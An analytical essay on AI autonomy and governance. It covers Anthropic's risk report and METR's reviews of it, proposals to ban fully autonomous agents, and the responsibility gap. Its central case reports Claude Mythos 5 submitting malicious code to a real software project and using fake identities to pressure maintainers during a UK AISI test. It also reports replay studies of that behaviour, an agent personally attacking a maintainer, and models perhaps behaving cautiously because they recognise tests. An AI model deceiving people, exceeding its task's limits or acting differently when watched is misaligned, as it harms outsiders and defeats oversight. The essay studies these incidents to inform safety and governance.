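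Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company can argue that its models are safe when tests alone can't establish it. "Autonomy" survives in this report as a label for the threat from misaligned models. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The argument for "low" has three main parts:

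1. **Capability.** The models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. **Alignment.** The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped its notice.
3. **Safeguards.** If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the damage, though Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown.

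In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

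These criticisms matter more than the agreement on "low", because an argument from limited capability weakens as models improve. Anthropic will then have to rely on the other two parts, which METR found less convincing. Mythos 5 had already taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British security test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

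Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed an early warning threshold. If the company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about that months later, the threshold is unlikely to give a warning at a definite moment.

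The disagreement also shows why it matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public report. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review. Unless it does, the company could mistakenly conclude that a model is below the threshold and have no obligation to get that conclusion checked.

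Better verification may not be enough if companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Some secrecy is unavoidable because the evidence may reveal how a company trains its models, but readers can't judge a claim of low risk if the most worrying examples are missing.

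### Any autonomy or a dangerous amount

The EU's definition and the companies' thresholds can give opposite results. The agent that screens job applications is a high-risk AI system under the Act, although it may be far from able to automate AI research. The August risk report also covered a model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. A model like that could be very important under Anthropic's policy, but AI research isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

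A company can't easily avoid a low autonomy threshold by describing its product differently. But meeting that threshold indicates almost nothing about danger, so the Act also needs its list of uses. The list works fairly well for unfair hiring, where the harm depends on the use, and less well for a model that could cause harm in almost any job if it had enough access. A high threshold targets such models more directly, but someone has to measure how close they are to it, and a company that writes its own threshold can also raise it.

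EU law contains some rules of the second kind. The Act has separate requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Commission can consider a model's level of autonomy, among other criteria, when deciding which models qualify. A recital also mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Neither passage specifies how much autonomy is too much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company's practices fit the new laws, includes loss of control among its risk tiers.

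GovAI describes companies' safety policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

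## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". This is stricter than safety thresholds, which let a company keep building more autonomous models as long as it adds safeguards. They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, have a better balance of risks and benefits.

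### A scale based on who controls the program

When a program contains a language model, its next step can depend on the model's output. Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much the model controls the program in this way. The shop in the last column is an invented example.

| Level | What the model controls | A shop's program for customer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Displays the model's summary of a message |
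| Router | Which of the set paths the program follows | Sends complaints to one department and orders to another |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what input | Looks up the order that the model identified |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Checks the order, checks the delivery, issues a refund and stops |
| Fully autonomous agent | Which functions exist, because it writes and runs new code | Writes and runs a program that refunds everyone whose parcel was late |

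This scale ranks agents differently from Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role. A business agent that changes customer records without asking anyone is at the top of their scale but is only a multi-step agent on this one, because its developers chose every function it has. An agent that writes a script and waits for approval before running it is lower on their scale but could be at the top of this one.

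The paper describes full autonomy in two different ways. Its table defines the top level as a model that creates and executes new code. By that wording, ordinary coding agents are fully autonomous, and developers were already selling them when the paper appeared. The definition in the text covers only agents that can go beyond limits somebody has set. This definition is more defensible but harder to apply, because a developer may not know whether an agent can get past its limits until it does.

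### Fourteen values

To support the proposed ban, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified 14 recurring values and considered what happens to each as people give agents more control.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" judges that greater autonomy increases the risks to nine of 14 values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For example, a model that misreads a request may pick the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent each later step builds on the mistake. An agent with access to someone's phone calls and social media could publish intimate information without consent. For the other five values (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), the paper predicts that both risks and benefits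 will grow.

These are reasoned judgements, and the paper reports no measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. Most of the arguments also describe a gradual increase in risk, which doesn't show why the top level in particular should be off limits. In one of the paper's examples, an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, but the agent would need only a payment function and wouldn't have to write new code.

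Security is the clearest exception, because the risk changes in kind at full autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a route nobody thought to block. This is the best reason for drawing the line at full autonomy, as Mitchell and colleagues do.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's section on sustainability, which suggests that more autonomous agents may be better at finding solutions people had not foreseen. An agent would often find such solutions by writing new code.

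"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" also cites a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control, but those people had other sources to check. Somebody who sees only an agent's own account of its work would find an error much harder to catch.

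### Two other proposals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy using a three-level scale from 1990. A Level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a Level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a Level 3 system develops its own objectives. A fully autonomous system is at Level 3 and has no "responsible human oversight". The paper lets developers and others decide what such oversight involves in each field, so a company could avoid the proposed ban with fairly weak supervision.

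The paper's 12 arguments cover risks from human extinction to job losses. Several have little to do with machines choosing their own goals. Face-recognition software can be biased while doing what its owner wants, and students can rely too heavily on a chatbot that acts only when asked. The paper also cites a rise in reported AI incidents, from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023. Many more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying it more attention, so the rise is poor evidence about autonomy.

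*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes developing powerful AI that is not an agent at all. This "Scientist AI" would consist of a model that generates theories to explain observations and a system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals in the world and no means of acting beyond its answers. It could speed up research. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

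This table applies the three proposals to the same systems. For Mitchell and colleagues, it uses the definition in their text.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Adewumi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business agent with fixed tools that never asks anyone | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous | An agent |
| Coding agent that cannot leave a sealed computer | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous | An agent |
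| Coding agent that can get past its limits to finish a job it was given | Fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous | An agent |
| Unsupervised system that picks its own research goals but has only fixed tools | Not fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | An agent |
| Model that only estimates probabilities | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous | Not an agent |

Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about general agents that are more capable than people, so they need not object to every system that counts as an agent. Their alternative has a weakness, because anybody could connect a question-answering system to a program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and then carries out the answer. The combined system would be an agent, although neither part is one on its own.

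Adewumi and colleagues' definition of full autonomy excludes some systems they consider dangerous. They write that a Level 2 autonomous weapon without responsible oversight would already be an existential threat. Because such a weapon pursues the objective its commander gave it, a ban covering only Level 3 would permit it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times on seven models, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Agents took unsanctioned action in ten of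 those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the testers had intended. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and used fake identities to press them to accept it. A member of the public recognised the code as malicious, and a maintainer rejected it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model was still trying when it used up its text budget.

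AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stresses that the model did not break out of its test environment, since the testers had given it internet access. The faulty instructions don't fully explain its behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

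This case fits Mitchell and colleagues' definition much better than Adewumi and colleagues'. Mythos 5 wrote and used code outside the scope of its task. But everything it did served the challenge the testers had set, so a ban on machines that develop their own objectives would not have covered it.

### What the replays found

Investigators later replayed the run many times in simulation, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when the replay started from an early point. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" may be responsible.

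In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample.

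They then added a section explicitly prohibiting attacks, but it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The prohibition therefore worked most of the time, though with so few samples the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Timing probably explains much of why a mention of harm made a big difference in Anthropic's results and none in AISI's. Anthropic made its edit before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI made its edits when the attack was about to begin. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI changed the facts the model had to reason about. If models are harder to divert once they have committed to a plan, a supervisor may achieve more by checking an agent's plan at the start than by checking later.

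Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often concluded on bad grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation, while they found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused this, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to be sure.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of samples included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

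These models had broadly the same freedom to act, so an agent's level of autonomy was a poor guide to how it would behave. This is a reason not to measure risk by autonomy level alone. Still, none of the models could have reached a real project without the access that people gave them.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better results, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of samples, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Developers who want to give the newer models more freedom can't yet tell which explanation is right.

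### How serious and how common

Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen a model deceive real people in this way before. It considered the breach of the task's limits slightly less serious than in an earlier incident, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made it very hard to succeed with them. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI had switched such safeguards off, so the incident doesn't test that claim.

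Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's transcripts. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. However, the transcripts came from Anthropic's tests and training, and most of them probably gave the model no opportunity to do such harm.

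Agents also misbehave outside tests. Anthropic cites an agent that submitted code to a widely used charting library and, when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software used in *Agents of Chaos*.

### Approval, its costs and its alternatives

Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to reject an agent's actions. One objection is that approval easily becomes a formality. Experienced users of coding agents often turn off approval requests, and those who leave them on may stop reading them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable.

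In AISI's incident, a human reviewer, the project's maintainer, stopped the attack. He was well placed to do so because he knew the project, had no stake in the agent's success and got a warning from someone who had examined the code independently. But Mythos 5 had aimed its deception at the people whose approval it needed, and requiring approval gives a dishonest agent a reason to mislead whoever grants it. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

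Approval also takes time. If an agent takes 600 actions overnight and each needs 20 seconds of attention, somebody has to stay awake to spend three hours and 20 minutes on them. Adewumi and colleagues answer the broader objection that people slow progress by saying that removing them makes them redundant and takes away their sense of worth. That is a reason to keep people involved in work, but it doesn't show that approving hundreds of small actions is a good use of their time. Mitchell and colleagues don't demand approval for every step, since their multi-step agents can go from one step to the next without asking.

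A third objection is that limiting what an agent can reach may make a ban unnecessary. AISI (2026) took this view of its own tests after the incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident.

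An agent that can write any code on a sealed computer can do little damage outside that computer. The definition in Mitchell and colleagues' text doesn't count such an agent as fully autonomous, so under that definition they and their critics want much the same thing. They disagree only if the proposed ban covers every agent that writes and runs code.

Limits can fail too, often because of human error. In all four incidents that Anthropic's search found, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. Many useful jobs need the internet, so a developer can't always keep the computer offline. For those jobs, it seems sensible to combine narrow permissions with monitoring and to require human approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, because a person can read three requests a day much more carefully than 600.

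### The responsibility gap

Keeping a person in control is also meant to ensure that somebody is responsible when things go wrong. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines threaten this. His argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
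2. A machine that changes its own rules while it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
3. Neither of them can therefore fairly bear responsibility for that behaviour, and the machine can't either.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers might have warned that the system could choose wrong targets, and blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons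 is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The main reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they didn't predict exactly what would happen. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog would bite. Michael Schmitt, an expert on the laws of war, argued in 2013 that a commander who knowingly sends out a weapon unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians commits a war crime, even if nobody controls the individual attack. Developers are also responsible for what they tested, what they left out and what they told their customers. The law can also make a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault.

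AISI wrote after its incident that it had not anticipated such severe behaviour, which is the kind of surprise Matthias had in mind. But it also accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. If the malicious code had hurt someone, it would have been reasonable to hold AISI responsible for those choices, and Anthropic for how it had trained the model. Anyone who repeated the test now, with the same access and no live monitoring, would have much less excuse.

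The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, but some of it remains. If everyone involved takes proper care and an agent still does something terrible, a court may be able to award compensation without anyone deserving blame. The same can happen when a medicine or a bridge causes harm. But harm caused by an agent may look like a deliberate wrong, such as a lie told to a particular person, and the victim may reasonably feel that someone should answer for it.

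### Blaming the supervisor

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator may serve to protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

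One of her examples is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018. Uber owned the car and had not designed its software to expect people to cross outside a crossing. The company had also recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The woman supervising the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

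She had been looking at her phone, and might have been able to brake in time if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, which people are known to do badly. Investigators faulted both her and the company, but only she was convicted.

This is a problem for any proposal that relies on human control. Requiring a supervisor always provides someone to blame, even if that person could not have prevented the harm. The supervisor's share of the blame should depend on how much they could see, how long they had to act and whether they had the authority to stop the machine. Where those were lacking, responsibility belongs with whoever designed the job.

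### Could a machine be to blame?

Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) argues that a sufficiently general AI might change its own final goal. Many writers on AI risk have thought this impossible for a rational agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's illustration is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI would avoid changing its goal because that would make it less likely to achieve its current one.

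Totschnig replies that this treats a goal as something separate from an agent's understanding of the world. In an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, an AI's goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven. If the AI concludes that there are no souls, it can't keep pursuing that goal, and the goal doesn't determine what should replace it.

Adewumi and colleagues believe that such changes have already happened, citing experiments in which models tried to disable oversight. But by their account, the researchers had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal. Like Mythos 5, the models apparently went too far in pursuing a goal that people had given them, rather than choosing a new one.

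A machine with goal-setting autonomy would not necessarily have moral autonomy. Quirks in its training might make its goals drift without giving it any reason to prefer the new ones. Moral autonomy in Kant's sense requires recognising a principle as binding and acting on it. An AI that gave up a goal because it concluded the goal was wrong would come closer, but people would still have to establish that it acted for that reason and did not just produce a plausible explanation.

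The results for Mythos 5 show how difficult that would be. Investigators started separate runs from the same edited summary. When they asked the model about the attack, it usually answered that a real person would be harmed, but when they let it resume the task, it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues raise the possibility that training taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly without having the same effect on how it carries out long tasks. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the model did what it believed to be wrong, as people sometimes do and are usually blamed for doing. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model accepts a principle as binding on itself.

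John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim argued in 2019 that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, because in Kant's tradition an agent is autonomous only if it acts for reasons that it could consistently allow everyone to act on. Adewumi and colleagues object that people are autonomous and still fight wars and discriminate. Hooker and Kim could answer that people who do these things are not acting autonomously in the Kantian sense. But this answer would make their claim much less reassuring, because a machine that sets its own goals could cause great harm without being autonomous in that sense.

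If a machine had moral autonomy, blaming it could make sense, because it could understand the accusation, accept that it had done wrong and change its conduct for that reason. Some philosophers would also require it to have free will or consciousness before it could be blamed. A machine that merely set its own goals would be a poor target for blame, although its developers could still retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. It would also be the hardest kind of machine to predict, so Matthias's argument would apply to it most strongly. That is a better reason for the ban Adewumi and colleagues propose than most of the 12 they list.

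Even if a machine deserved blame for what it did, that would not excuse its makers. Two people who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame for it, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. If a company released a machine that could choose its own goals and that nobody could stop, the company would be responsible for that decision, whatever the machine then chose to do.
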